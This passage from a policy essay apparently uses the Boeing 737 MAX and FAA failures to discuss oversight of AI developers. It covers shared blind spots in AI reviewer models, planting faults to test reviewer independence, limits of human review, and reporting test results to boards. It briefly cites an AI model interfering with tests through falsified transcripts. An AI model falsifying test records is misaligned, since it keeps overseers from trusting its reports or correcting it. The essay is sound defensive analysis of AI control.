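| 100% (identical blind spots) | 100 |

Adding a third identical reviewer would still leave 100 faults, whereas three independent reviewers would leave one. Two copies of a model probably fall between identical and independent reviewers, since different instructions can lead them to catch different faults.

A developer can measure how independent its own reviewers are by planting known faults. If it plants 200 and the first reviewer misses 20, a second, independent reviewer who also misses 10% of faults should miss about two of those 20. If the second misses 15 of them, the two reviews are far from independent, even if the reviewers work in separate teams.

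People also share blind spots, as when Boeing and the FAA accepted the same assumption about how pilots would react. But a company's engineers differ in training and experience, while a developer may use a single model for thousands of reviews a day. The developer could reduce shared blind spots by using a different company's model as the second reviewer, though it might not want a competitor to see its code, and models trained on similar data could still make similar mistakes.

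It is unrealistic for people to review every change when AI agents make so many. If agents make 1,000 changes a day and a person needs 20 minutes to check each one, the reviews take 333 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 42 people. A developer could instead require human approval only for changes to access, logs and the approval system itself, and use automatic tests and random checks for the rest. Agents also shouldn't be able to decide which changes need human approval.

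*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. If each agent had a named owner, a company would know which agents to stop or reassign when an employee leaves.

They also want developers to publish how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. The comparison would be useful if checking time stayed the same while the amount of new code doubled, but a developer could inflate the checking time by letting reports sit unread for a month. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a more informative measure, the number of decisions that changed after someone challenged them.

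### Why technical rules need basic controls

A good technical standard does little good if managers can alter a test result, ignore it or keep it from the board. At Boeing, the 10-second test appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of the employees who checked designs for the FAA knew about it. A better test would not have helped if the company had treated its result the same way.

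Tests can also be compromised while they are running. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing, while trying to get the MAX back into service after the crashes, inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. At an AI developer, the model itself may interfere, as the falsified transcripts of 2026 suggest.

Even Campos and colleagues supplement their thresholds with a person responsible for each risk, board oversight of senior managers' decisions, and an independent audit function that can challenge those decisions. Without these, the executive who wants to release a model could also decide that its safeguards stop 95% of attacks.

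Despite this dependence, technical standards need not wait until developers have perfected their basic controls. A company that reliably reports the results of a poorly designed test to its board will still make bad decisions. Lawmakers can also write rules that serve both purposes, such as requiring the testing team to send all results, including those that managers consider unrepresentative, directly to the board's safety committee and the regulator. A similar rule in aviation would have given the FAA the result of the 10-second test almost six years before the first crash.
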